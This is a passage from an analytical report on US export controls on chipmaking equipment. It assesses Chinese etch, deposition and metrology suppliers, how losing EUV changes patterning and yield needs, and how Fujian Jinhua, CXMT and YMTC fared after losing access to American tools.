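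The last of the five processes fills holes and trenches with metal. A gap left in the middle would raise the electrical resistance or break the connection. Machines that fill from the bottom up, which the 3B090 control covered, help prevent such gaps. AMEC lists a tungsten machine of this kind among its development projects. When AMEC published its annual report, a memory chipmaker had approved sample wafers from the machine but had not yet decided whether to try it in its fab.

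Fabs are also replacing tungsten with molybdenum in the tallest memory stacks, so a Chinese company that has mastered tungsten can still be a generation behind. Archer said that the chipmakers that had committed to molybdenum in NAND had chosen Lam's equipment. AMEC launched its own molybdenum machine in September 2026.

### Which Chinese tools are working in fabs

AMEC divides its development work into a feasibility stage, an alpha machine, a beta machine and volume production. An alpha machine usually stays in the maker's laboratory, where customers can send sample wafers. A beta machine goes to a customer's fab for validation. A satisfied customer may make the machine its standard, or baseline, tool for a process step and order more.

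The table gives the most advanced stage reached by the nearest Chinese suppliers. "Maker" marks a company's own claim. The list of leading foreign firms comes mainly from Khan and colleagues' 2019 data, so the firms' order may have changed.

| Step | What the fab must control | Leading foreign firms | Nearest Chinese firms | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conductor etch | Even rate, vertical walls | Lam, Applied Materials | AMEC, NAURA | AMEC in volume use by over 50 customers, including some steps on advanced logic lines (maker) |
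| Ordinary dielectric etch | Even rate, clean stop | Tokyo Electron, Lam | AMEC | Volume use, including several DRAM steps at CXMT (maker) |
| Deep holes for 3D NAND | Depth-to-width ratio, straightness | Lam, Tokyo Electron | AMEC | 60:1 in volume use (maker); 70:1–90:1 machine launched |
| Selective etch for gate-all-around | Selectivity, damage to silicon | Applied Materials, Lam | AMEC | First machine shipped, to a research customer |
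| Through-silicon vias | Even depth, smooth walls | Lam | AMEC | Repeat orders for advanced packaging; validated for 3D chips (maker) |
| Sputtering | Coverage inside holes, purity | Applied Materials, ULVAC | NAURA | Tools for key materials at 28 nm and above by 2021 |
| Plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition | Thickness across many films | Applied Materials, Lam | Piotech | Largest installed base among such tools in China, in press reports |
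| Atomic layer deposition | Even coat in deep structures | ASM International, Tokyo Electron, Kokusai | Piotech, NAURA, AMEC | 14 nm tools on sale by 2021; AMEC's metal-gate tools validated by some logic customers, on trial at others (maker) |
| Epitaxy | Crystal quality, composition | Applied Materials, ASM International | AMEC | Volume validation at 28/22 nm; customer trials at 7 nm and below (maker) |
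| Metal fill | Gaps, resistance | Lam, Applied Materials | AMEC | Tungsten in volume use (maker); molybdenum machine launched |

Chinese tools are strongest in ordinary etching and weakest in the selective etching, atomic layer deposition and epitaxy that the newest transistors need. AMEC says its 60:1 aspect-ratio etchers entered volume use in 2024 for holes and in 2025 for trenches. TrendForce's *AMEC Targets 60% High-End Market Coverage Within Five Years* (2026) reports that the company's next deep etcher is still in qualification on a production line. Shenyang-based Piotech specialises in deposition. DIGITIMES reports that SiCarrier, a toolmaker with links to Huawei, exhibited advanced equipment at a trade show in October 2026, but an exhibit does not show how a machine performs in a fab.

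Much of this evidence comes from AMEC, whose auditor checked its accounts but not its descriptions of its technology. The accounts record 9.8 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) of etch equipment sales in 2025, up 35% on the year before. Its two largest customers provided 59% of its revenue. Chipmakers are unlikely to have spent this much on machines that did not work, even with Beijing pressing them to buy Chinese. But the accounts don't divide sales by process step, so they don't show whether chipmakers bought the machines for the hardest etches. AMEC also gave some customers discounts in 2025, which suggests that it won some of these sales on price.

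AMEC has much less of a record in deposition than in etch. Its low-pressure chemical vapour deposition machines, which include its tungsten tools, brought in 506 million yuan, about a twentieth of its etch sales. TrendForce repeats a claim that six of the company's nine core deposition products have been in stable mass production for over a year, but the annual report lists several deposition machines as still on trial or at the sample stage. The six may include machines AMEC makes for power chips.

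China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) puts AMEC's total at 8,800 process chambers on more than 220 production lines as of June 2026. A chamber is the part of a machine that holds the wafer during processing, and one machine can have several. About 6,800 of AMEC's chambers at the end of 2025 were for etching, so the larger total probably includes deposition tools and machines for making LEDs.

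AMEC's best-known claim is that its etchers work on 3 nm production lines abroad. If so, they do only a small part of the work there. AMEC's revenue from Taiwan, where TSMC makes its most advanced chips, fell by 32% in 2025 to 215 million yuan, under 2% of its total. Khan and colleagues had earlier found that TSMC used AMEC machines at 7 nm and 5 nm, but not for the finest features.

Reports about TSMC are also hard to reconcile. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that TSMC verified AMEC's 5 nm etcher in 2018, whereas van Gerven wrote in January 2026 that 5 nm tools had entered validation there. The two accounts may concern different machines or different steps. TrendForce also cites industry sources who said TSMC's fab in Nanjing had ordered 5 nm dielectric etchers. TSMC does not make 5 nm chips in Nanjing, so "5 nm" must describe what AMEC designed the machine to do, not the chips the fab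 would make with it.

Other assessments support a cautious reading. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) places etch and deposition in a "rapid substitution phase", but Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) says that AMEC and NAURA still trail foreign companies in scale and technology. AMEC concedes that Chinese equipment lags in range, performance and capacity for mass production.

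### One metal layer, made in two ways

The need for etch and deposition also depends on which scanner a fab has. SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* gives a pitch of 24–32 nm for the finest metal layers in 7 nm and 5 nm chips. A standard EUV scanner, with a numerical aperture of 0.33, has a theoretical minimum pitch of about 20 nm, so it can print a 32 nm layer in one exposure. An immersion scanner cannot, but it can easily print lines at a pitch of 128 nm, which self-aligned quadruple patterning then divides by four.

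*How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2*, a post on the engineering blog The Chip Collective, lists one or two exposures, one deposition and one etch for the EUV layer. This example uses one exposure. For quadruple patterning, Semiconductor Digest reports a Tokyo Electron process with one immersion exposure, two atomic layer depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches. The two depositions are only for the films that form the lines, so a fair comparison adds a third for the film underneath, which receives the finished pattern.

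A circuit also needs breaks in the long lines that quadruple patterning produces, and these breaks need patterning too, as SemiWiki explains. In an example that the blog semisani attributes to Intel, two extra masks block parts of the lines. If each extra mask requires an exposure, a deposition and an etch, the full count is as follows.

| Steps to pattern one layer at 32 nm pitch | Single EUV exposure | Quadruple patterning, immersion |
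|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 1 | 3 |
| Depositions | 1 | 5 |
| Etches | 1 | 8 (6 plasma, 2 wet) |
| Measurements, if the fab checks every step | 4 | 19 |

The measurement row assumes two checks after each exposure, for alignment and line width, and one after each deposition and etch. Real fabs skip some of these checks and measure only a sample of wafers. If they checked only the exposures and the final etch, the totals would be 3 and 7. The table leaves out filling the trenches with metal and polishing them, which both methods require.

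These numbers depend on the design. chentfred's *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes* proposes a layout for future chips that would need five immersion masks without EUV, compared with three immersion masks and one EUV mask. chentfred thinks the all-immersion version would be better on cost and speed, but no fab has shown that it can make chips this way at a good yield.

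### Does the EUV ban strengthen the other controls?

One claim about the controls is that denying China EUV increases the leverage of etch and deposition tools. In the example, losing EUV adds seven etches and four depositions to a single layer. The effect on a whole chip is smaller, because most layers are coarse enough to print in one pass. Suppose a chip has 80 patterned layers that would each need one etch if the fab had EUV. If four of them switch to quadruple patterning, the number of etches rises by 35%, from 80 to 108. If twelve switch, it roughly doubles, to 164. Depositions rise by 20% in the first case and 60% in the second. These percentages are probably too high for a real chip, since a fab also deposits and etches many films without printing a new pattern.

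Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* points out that more steps also mean more ways to ruin a chip. In the example, quadruple patterning adds 13 exposure, deposition and etch steps to each layer. If each added step left 99.9% of the chips intact, a fab that switched twelve layers to quadruple patterning would lose about 14% of its output. Slightly inferior etchers and deposition tools would therefore reduce yield more in a fab without EUV than in one with it.

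The first claim is therefore right about quantity, but the extra steps are not equally hard for Chinese suppliers. The etches are mostly thin and shallow, close to the work that Chinese machines already do. The films on the sides of the lines require very even atomic layer deposition, and Chinese companies had almost no share of the world market for that equipment in 2024. The EUV ban thus strengthens controls on atomic layer deposition considerably, but controls on most etchers only somewhat.

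The added leverage may not last, because the ban also creates business for China's toolmakers. According to AMEC's annual report, the limits of existing scanners make etching and deposition more important, which creates an opportunity for rapid growth. AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, has said that multi-patterning can reach 5 nm without EUV, but he has an obvious interest in promoting a method that sells etchers. TrendForce's 2025 article calls reaching 3 nm this way uncertain.

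EUV doesn't remove the need for etch and deposition tools. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* notes that chipmakers use self-aligned multi-patterning with or without EUV. In *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, the Belgian research centre imec made the lines by quadruple patterning and used EUV to place the breaks in them. The EUV ban hardly changes the leverage of etch controls over 3D NAND, because the deep holes would be just as hard to make if Chinese fabs had EUV.

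Another claim is that limiting scanners caps China's demand for etch and deposition tools, because a patterned wafer has to pass through a scanner. On this view, a country with a fixed number of scanners can process only so many wafers, so extra etchers would stand idle.

But the number of etches per exposure depends on the patterning method. The fab in the example could also make its 32 nm layer by printing and etching it three times at a pitch of 96 nm, which would take three exposures and three etches. Quadruple patterning also takes three exposures, but it needs eight etches. Two fabs with identical scanners could therefore need very different numbers of etchers.

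Memory chips weaken the claim further. Doubling the number of film pairs in a 3D NAND chip doubles the depositions in the stack and makes the holes etched through it much deeper, but adds few fine exposures. Stacking DRAM chips adds etching and deposition for the vertical connections, which need only coarse printing. Chinese memory makers could keep buying more etch and deposition tools for years without buying many new scanners.

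For advanced logic, a scanner limit would eventually cap demand, but probably not soon. By the estimate in the previous section, the scanners China bought in 2024 alone could in theory process more than ten times as many wafers as Huawei needs for its AI chips. The cap will matter once China has used up that spare capacity or its older scanners wear out faster than it can replace them.

### Replacing one step at a time

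A fab can switch from American to Chinese equipment one step at a time, because each machine does one job on a wafer and passes it on. Managers can start by giving a Chinese etcher an undemanding step, keep Lam's machines for the deep holes, and give the Chinese machine harder steps as it improves. An early failure then affects one step, and the fab can send wafers back to the older machines. Lithography allows some of this too, since a weaker scanner can print the coarser layers. But the finest layers all need the best scanners, and every scanner has to align its pattern with the patterns other scanners have printed.

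Replacing foreign tools one process step at a time helps Chinese toolmakers because each step they win brings revenue and experience. AMEC says it used to take three to five years to develop a new machine and now takes two or less. Wang Zhiyue of the China Electronic Production Equipment Industry Association told Yicai Global that more than 10 or even 20 companies often compete to make the same type of tool. Many will fail, and front-end equipment has fewer close rivals than packaging equipment, but a chipmaker that rejects one Chinese machine can often try another.

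Replacing a machine is slow mainly because the steps depend on one another. Engineers run each machine to a recipe that sets its gases, pressure, power, temperature and timing, and they tune the recipe to the films that arrive from earlier steps. In quadruple patterning, for example, the gaps between the finished lines should all be equal, but *SAQP pitch walk metrology using single target metrology* identifies three that can vary independently. They depend on the original exposure, two rounds of etching and two depositions. If a replacement deposition tool leaves a film half a nanometre thicker, the gaps will change even though the etcher is working as before. Engineers may then have to retune several machines to accommodate the new one.

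Toolmakers treat this matching as valuable. AMEC justified buying a controlling stake in Sizone, which makes polishing machines, partly by arguing that a coordinated set of tools would greatly shorten the time customers spend on tuning and validation. AMEC has an interest in selling more machines to each customer, but its argument also implies that mixing suppliers causes real delays. Lam and Applied Materials benefit from the same effect, because a fab whose recipes suit their machines has a reason to keep buying from them.

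After retuning, the fab has to requalify the process by running test wafers, measuring them, testing the finished chips and checking that the results hold over time. This can be slow even for experienced companies. DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that Samsung and SK Hynix had begun testing AMEC etchers about two years earlier, for possible use in their Chinese plants. Neither company has yet had to switch, so the long trial may reflect caution as much as any fault in the machines. A Chinese fab that has lost its American supplier has less time. It may have to put a new etcher into production before its yield matches the old one's, and lose chips while its engineers improve the recipe.

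## Engineering evidence: metrology and inspection

Test wafers can qualify a replacement etcher only if the fab can measure them, so losing metrology and inspection tools would make every other machine harder to replace too. A fab could still run without these tools, but it would take longer to trace faults and would scrap more wafers in the meantime.

### What each machine sees

Overlay tools measure how far a new pattern is out of line with earlier ones. Etching would make an error permanent, so the fab measures while the pattern exists only in photoresist. If the error is too large, the fab can strip off the resist and print again.

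Film-thickness tools shine polarised light on the wafer and calculate the thickness from the reflection. Light can't pass through most metal films, so some tools use a very short laser pulse to send a sound wave through the metal, then time the echo.

Critical-dimension tools measure the width of the features that matter most. Optical versions shine light on a repeating pattern and compare the reflection with computer models to work out the pattern's width, height and slope. Electron-beam versions image the features directly but measure fewer places.

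Optical inspection machines search patterned wafers for defects, usually by comparing each chip with its neighbours. Bright-field machines form an image from reflected light and are suited to finding the smallest pattern defects. Dark-field machines collect only scattered light, so they find particles quickly.

Electron beams can reveal defects too small for optical inspection to detect, but they are slow. Optical inspection can be more than 1,000 times as fast, according to *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the annual report summary of Skyverse, a Shenzhen toolmaker. Fabs therefore search for defects optically and use electron beams to examine suspicious spots or small samples.

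Mask inspection matters because a flaw on a mask can appear in every chip the fab prints from it. Japan's Lasertec is the only company that sells machines for inspecting patterned EUV masks with EUV light. That monopoly adds little leverage while China has no EUV scanners. But multi-patterning requires more masks per layer, and the fab has to inspect all of them.

The table combines world sales from Skyverse's summary with the progress that Chinese companies report. Jingce, Skyverse's main domestic rival, makes its claims in its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (武汉精测电子集团, 2026). Some of the detail on Skyverse comes from *光学+电子束+X 光一站式布局领先* (郭, 吕 and 汤, 2026), a note by analysts at the broker Huatai, who recommend Skyverse's shares.

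| Type of tool | World sales, 2024 | Leading foreign firms | Chinese progress, by the makers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | $0.91 billion | KLA, ASML | Skyverse sells a third-generation machine |
| Film thickness | $0.53 billion | KLA, Onto, Nova | Jingce: customers have accepted some models on 7 nm lines |
| Optical critical dimension | $1.30 billion | KLA, Nova, Onto | Jingce: the same |
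| Electron-beam critical dimension | $0.87 billion | Hitachi High-Tech, Applied Materials | Jingce has delivered to a line between 10 and 19 nm; Skyverse has a prototype |
| Bright-field inspection | $2.79 billion | KLA, Applied Materials | Jingce: accepted at 28 nm, delivered at 14 nm; Skyverse's machine on trial |
| Dark-field inspection | $1.05 billion | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse sells in volume to logic and memory makers |
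| Electron-beam inspection and review | $1.39 billion | Applied Materials, ASML, KLA | Jingce: review machine accepted on 7 nm lines |
| Mask inspection | $1.81 billion | KLA, Lasertec | Neither company lists a machine |

### What extra defects cost

Chipmakers estimate the effect of defects with a standard formula. If fatal defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of chips that escape them all is

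yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres, D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718.

An AI processor die might measure 6 square centimetres, and about 90 of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. Suppose one fab has 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre and another, with poorer inspection, has 0.3. Each must make 1.6 million good dies, Huawei's reported target for 2026. The scanner hours below assume 100 passes per wafer at 275 wafers an hour, in line with the earlier estimate for 7 nm production.

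| | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 55% | 17% |
| Good dies per wafer | 49 | 15 |
| Wafers needed | 32,000 | 108,000 |
| Scanner hours | 11,800 | 39,100 |

The second fab needs 3.3 times as many wafers. At an illustrative $10,000 per wafer, a good die costs about $670 there, compared with $200 at the first fab. The extra wafers take about 27,000 hours of scanner time, which three scanners could provide by running nonstop for a year. China bought about 90 scanners in 2024. At this volume, poor yield wastes money and time on other machines more than it uses up the supply of scanners. If Huawei wanted ten times as many dies, the extra wafers would occupy more than 30 scanners.

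The effect of defects on yield depends heavily on chip size. For a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, the same two defect densities give yields of 90% and 74%, so the second fab needs only 22% more wafers. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on an improved version of its 7 nm-class process, without EUV. This doesn't show that SMIC can make large AI processors at a reasonable cost.

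The formula somewhat underestimates yield because defects often cluster, which spares other parts of the wafer. Designers can also include spare circuits so that a chip survives a fault. The threefold gap in defects is an assumption, because no public data isolate how much inspection tools reduce defects.

Good inspection mainly helps engineers learn faster. If they cut the defect density by 10% a month, it falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in about ten months. At 5% a month, that takes about 21 months. Each new generation of chips then brings new problems, and Skyverse cites a Yole Group estimate that fatal defects increase by 50% from one node to the next. A fab whose engineers learn slowly may still be fixing one process when its competitors start selling chips from the next.

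### Why multi-patterning needs more measurement

The fab in the earlier example could make a layer with a 32 nm pitch by printing and etching it three times at 96 nm. A single EUV exposure would need one overlay check, against the layer below. Three exposures need three of those checks, plus one for each pair of new patterns, which makes six. In general, n exposures create

n + n(n − 1) ÷ 2

relationships to control, so four exposures create ten.

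The errors also combine. Suppose the fab aligns each pattern separately to the layer below, with an error of 2.5 nm, the figure given earlier for ASML's NXT:1980i. If the errors are independent, the typical error between two of the new patterns is

√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 nm.

At a 32 nm pitch, the gaps between lines are about 16 nm wide, so misalignment alone could use up more than a fifth of a gap. A single EUV exposure avoids this error because it prints all the lines at once.

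A fab can correct only the errors it can measure. By a common rule of thumb, a measuring tool's error should be no more than a tenth of the tolerance. For a tolerance of 2.5 nm, the limit is 0.25 nm, or roughly the width of an atom.

Graphien (2023), an anonymous engineer writing in *Litho World & Commerce*, explains how a fab can reduce overlay errors without a better scanner. Using the same scanner for every exposure on a wafer nearly halves the error, which would reduce it from 3.5 nm to about 1.8 nm, but the wafer then has to wait if that scanner breaks down. The fab can also measure overlay more often, which requires more overlay tools, or strip and reprint the wafers that fail, which requires more scanners. If 30% of wafers need reprinting, the fab needs 30% more scanners.

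Chinese fabs that use older scanners to make 7 nm chips need more measurement than a fab with EUV, so controls on overlay tools reinforce the controls on lithography. Self-aligned patterning partly avoids the need for overlay measurement because deposited films position the lines. However, it requires more measurement of film thickness and line width, where Chinese toolmakers have made more progress than in the most demanding kinds of inspection.

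### 100%, 25% or 10%

Published figures for China's share of this segment range from zero to a quarter. McGuire testified that the leading foreign companies have "a 100% market share in all metrology and inspection tools". He was referring to the world's five largest toolmakers and the most advanced equipment. Taken literally, the claim is wrong even among foreign suppliers, because Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec, Onto and Nova also sell these tools and are not among the five.

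A more reasonable reading is that American and allied companies supply all the most advanced tools, though even that is a little too strong if Chinese fabs have accepted Jingce's machines on 7 nm lines. It also leaves out a diplomatic complication. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have their own rules covering some of these tools, but Nova is Israeli, so a complete ban would also involve Israel's government.

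The origin of the 25% figure is uncertain. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) credits the overall 35% to the Chinese industry association but takes the 25% for metrology from Anue, a Taiwanese news site. It calls the figure a "domestic substitution rate" but does not specify whether the rate is measured by number of machines or by value. In February 2026, 周 and 李 (2026), analysts at a Chinese broker, put localisation in metrology and inspection, resist tracks, cleaning and lithography at under 25%. Some later uses of the number may have treated this upper limit as an estimate.

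Measures by value are much lower. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Bernstein, estimates that Chinese companies supplied 10% of China's process-control equipment in 2025. Yole Group's figure, cited earlier, is about 12%.

Company accounts support the lower range. Skyverse had revenue of 2.05 billion yuan in 2025. Jingce's semiconductor sales were about 560 million yuan in the first half of that year, mostly from metrology and inspection, so its annual total for these tools was probably around 1 billion. Together the two companies sold roughly $440 million of these tools, about 10% of the $4.45 billion that Yole estimates China spent on them. To reach 25%, Chinese suppliers would have needed sales of $1.1 billion.

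Estimates of the market's size differ. Jingce cites a figure of $5.58 billion, which would reduce the two companies' share to 8%. KLA alone reported $4.01 billion of revenue from China in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware. That total probably includes servicing, but it still suggests that Yole's estimate of Chinese spending is low.

As with the overall localisation rates, the higher figure may be a count of machines. If so, the average Chinese tool would cost between a third and two-fifths as much as the average foreign one. That gap is plausible because Chinese companies have sold mostly simpler machines.

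### Is this the hardest segment to replace?

Fuller wrote in 2023 that process control had some of the highest technical barriers in chipmaking equipment. Chinese suppliers had made little progress beyond simple jobs, such as inspecting wafers before production. Chipmakers were wary of unproven machines because a bad measurement can lead engineers to adjust a process that was working. KLA also collected data from the advanced fabs that used its tools and used it to make the tools more precise, an advantage competitors could not get by copying its hardware.

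The data problem persists. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and fabs as the critical barrier to qualifying Chinese equipment for advanced production. But export controls are giving Chinese suppliers more of that feedback by pushing fabs towards them, as happened in etch. Jingce's customers include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, and more than 70% of its new semiconductor orders in the first half of 2026 were for nodes below 28 nm.

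Recent growth also suggests that China can make headway here. Lin, Rasgon and colleagues estimate that Chinese process-control suppliers increased their sales by 63% in 2025, faster than etch suppliers (37%) and almost as fast as deposition suppliers (67%). But the process-control suppliers started from a very small base. Localisation in process control was about a third of the rate in dry etch (31%) and deposition (27%).

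Among the broad categories, only lithography and resist tracks did worse than process control in the Bernstein estimates. Fuller considers tracks much easier to make than scanners, so process control is a strong candidate for the hardest broad segment after lithography. Some narrower types of tool, such as atomic layer deposition machines, may be just as hard.

Progress within the segment is uneven too. The types of equipment that Jingce reports selling to 7 nm lines (film thickness, optical critical dimension and electron-beam review) accounted for about 17% of world process-control sales in 2024, compared with 32% for bright-field and mask inspection. The most advanced bright-field machines Jingce has delivered are for 14 nm, and the customer has yet to accept the latest one. Neither of the two leading Chinese suppliers lists a mask-inspection product, which suggests a serious gap, although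 other Chinese companies may be working on one.

"Accepted on a 7 nm line" means only that a customer was satisfied with a machine at some step, which may not have been a difficult one. The report doesn't give the number of machines customers accepted or compare their performance with KLA's. In September 2026, Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, still listed advanced metrology and inspection alongside EUV as areas where China had a significant technological gap.

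### Can Chinese fabs live with low yield?

Low yield might not matter much if Beijing is willing to pay for it. The consultancy Capstone argues in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* that state support helps SMIC absorb high costs and that China can narrow the gap in computing power by making "good enough" chips in large numbers. SMIC can evidently afford some waste, since its net profit in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 262% higher than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). But profits on SMIC's many ordinary chips may be covering losses on its advanced ones.

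The example above supports Capstone's argument at Huawei's present volume, since the extra wafers would need only about three more scanners. The argument is weaker if China wants to match American computing power. In November 2025 McGuire put the best American AI chip at five times the performance of China's best. If the dies were the same size, a fab with the higher defect density would need five times as many good dies and 3.3 times as many wafers per good die, or about 17 times as many wafers for the same computing power. Subsidies can pay for those wafers, but the fab also needs enough machines to process them.

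Public yield figures don't show how much waste SMIC is tolerating. A press report reposted on SemiWiki put the expected yield of its 5 nm process at about 30%. An online tipster claimed 60–70%, according to Wccftech, and another tipster dismissed that claim as invented. The numbers may not conflict, because yield depends on chip size. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson yield formula gives 30% for a 6-square-centimetre chip and 82% for a 1-square-centimetre chip. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC has disclosed yield losses connected with equipment maintenance and validation. This disclosure is better evidence that tools other than scanners affect SMIC's output, though it isn't specific to inspection.

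A fab short of inspection tools could also check fewer wafers. All fabs check only a sample, and a stable process needs less checking than a new one. But with fewer checks, faults go unnoticed for longer. If a machine starts ruining every wafer, a fab that checks one wafer in ten will lose about five on average before the next check, while one that checks one in a hundred will lose about 50. Lighter sampling is therefore reasonable for a mature 28 nm process but a poor choice for 7 nm multi-patterning, which needs more measurement to work at all.

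Chinese fabs also own a large stock of imported tools. Lin, Rasgon and colleagues report that KLA's revenue from China more than quadrupled from 2018 to 2024, growing 28% a year, then fell by less than 10% in 2025. Because KLA faced so little local competition, they interpret the fall as a sign that customers had bought early. An optical inspection machine and its light source need maintenance, but the machine can last for many years because, unlike an etcher, it has no process chamber exposed to reactive plasma or corrosive gas.

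Inspection machines that fabs already own weaken the effect of export controls more on existing production lines than on future ones. Each new generation of chips has smaller features, so smaller flaws can ruin a chip. A KLA machine that finds the important defects at 7 nm may miss many of them at 5 nm, even if it works as well as when the fab bought it.

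## Chipmakers that lost access to American tools

A fab that already owns its machines should withstand an export ban better than one still waiting for deliveries. Four Chinese chipmakers provide a rough test. The United States cut off Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and YMTC in 2022, restricted SMIC in stages from 2020, and has never fully cut off CXMT.

### Fujian Jinhua: stopped at the pilot line

The United States added Jinhua to its Entity List at the end of October 2018, when the company was less than three years old. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes a $6 billion plant in the city of Jinjiang with about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month. Jinhua was months away from its deadline for starting full production, at about 60,000 wafers a month. Its partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, supplied the manufacturing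 process and had about 300 engineers on the project.

Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement. Lam and KLA recalled their engineers too. ASML, though not American, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October. By November, Jinhua's managers were looking for equipment in Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, while NAURA kept delivering equipment.

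The engineers who knew the process left next. Clarke's *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture* reported that UMC was moving about 140 of them off the project. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that more than 200 had soon returned to Taiwan. It also cited a Financial Times report that production would stop by March 2019 as imported materials ran out. Jinhua went from rapid expansion to a shutdown in about five months.

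Jinhua did eventually make chips. In November 2024, Han's *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* named it among the Chinese companies competing in DDR4, an older type of DRAM. A year later, TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 8Gb DDR4 Memory Functional Analysis* (2025) identified a Jinhua chip made on a 25 nm process. But the large plant is still unfinished. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports a forecast by Citrini Research that the first phase will receive its equipment by the end of 2026 and produce 60,000 wafers a month between 2027 and 2029. Jinhua had expected to start production on that scale in 2018 or 2019, so the forecast would put it at least eight years late.

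The tool ban was only one cause of Jinhua's shutdown. Jinhua lost ASML, UMC and its American suppliers almost simultaneously, and American prosecutors accused it of stealing trade secrets from Micron. UMC also faced charges, which gave UMC its own reason to leave. The machines stayed on the pilot line, so the shutdown probably had more to do with missing materials and engineers than with undelivered tools.

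The ban on new tools better explains why Jinhua did not expand. The company had yet to buy most of its equipment, and in mid-November Applied Materials issued a weak sales forecast partly because it had counted on "meaningful" orders from Jinhua.

Jinhua was also unlucky with the market. The industry association SEMI had expected chipmakers to spend 3% more on memory plants in 2019. SEMI's *Dark Clouds Appear in Sunny Skies* instead forecast a 19% fall, including a 23% fall for DRAM. SK Hynix, an established producer, was expected to slow its DRAM expansion.

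### CXMT: the rival that kept its suppliers

CXMT is a useful comparison because it went through the same slump. In 2018 CXMT, then called Innotron, was at almost the same stage as Jinhua. I-Connect007's *Major Chinese Memory Companies Arrange Trial Production to Begin in 2H18* covered both companies' plans for trial production in the second half of that year. In November 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both companies to be forced out of the market.

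Washington put only Jinhua on the Entity List. CXMT was still not on it in November 2025, when McGuire testified. CXMT's capacity grew from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 by the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (Zhang, 2026) puts CXMT's share of the world DRAM market at 10% in the second quarter of 2026, the fourth largest.

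Access to American tools is the clearest difference between the two companies, but not the only one. Jinhua, unlike CXMT, relied on a foreign partner that could withdraw. Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips* reports that the Hefei government provided 80% of the first 18 billion yuan invested in CXMT and supported it through years of losses. Jinhua also had public money, mainly from Fujian province, so subsidies alone do not explain why CXMT grew and Jinhua stopped.

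CXMT's history also suggests that Jinhua would have been late anyway. The 2018 forecast put the two companies' combined capacity at 250,000 wafers a month by 2020–2021. CXMT, with American tools, had reached only 100,000 by the start of 2024, so it must have passed 60,000, the size of Jinhua's first phase, earlier. If Jinhua would otherwise have kept pace with CXMT, and it reaches 60,000 in 2027, the events of 2018 will have delayed it by at least three years, but probably fewer than eight.

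American rules restricted CXMT for a time. From October 2022 they covered plants making DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines) of 18 nm or less. CXMT's advanced process fell within that limit. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, explain that the 2023 revision changed how half-pitch was calculated, which put the same process just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. They add that Applied Materials had made more than $3 billion from CXMT and may have lobbied over the rule. CXMT then nearly tripled its capacity in two years.

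CXMT made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan (about $11.5 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). It had reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6, a new generation of low-power memory. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume.

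It is hard to know how much of that gap comes from export controls. Stacking memory requires some of the etch and deposition tools that the United States restricts, but a company earning an 87% gross margin, mostly on ordinary DRAM, also has little commercial reason to hurry into a more difficult product.

### YMTC: an established plant loses most of its etch suppliers

YMTC was in a much stronger position than Jinhua when it lost its American suppliers. The company dates from 2016, and in 2022 it was among the first in the world to launch 3D NAND with more than 200 layers, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026). But it had built its production lines around American machines. Fuller gives the suppliers' shares of its etch purchases in 2021:

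| Supplier | Country of owner | Share of YMTC's etch purchases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | United States | 46% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 17.9% |
| Applied Materials | United States | 11.3% |
| AMEC | China | 8.5% |
| NAURA | China | 7.5% |
| Mattson (E-Town) | China | 4.7% |

American companies therefore supplied at least 57% of its etch equipment and Chinese companies about 21%. In deposition, the Chinese share was only 10%.

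Within about a week of the October 2022 rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory (YMTC) or preparing to, Bloomberg reported in *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. The US added YMTC to the Entity List in December. Fuller found that officials were much stricter with YMTC's licences than with those of SMIC or CXMT.

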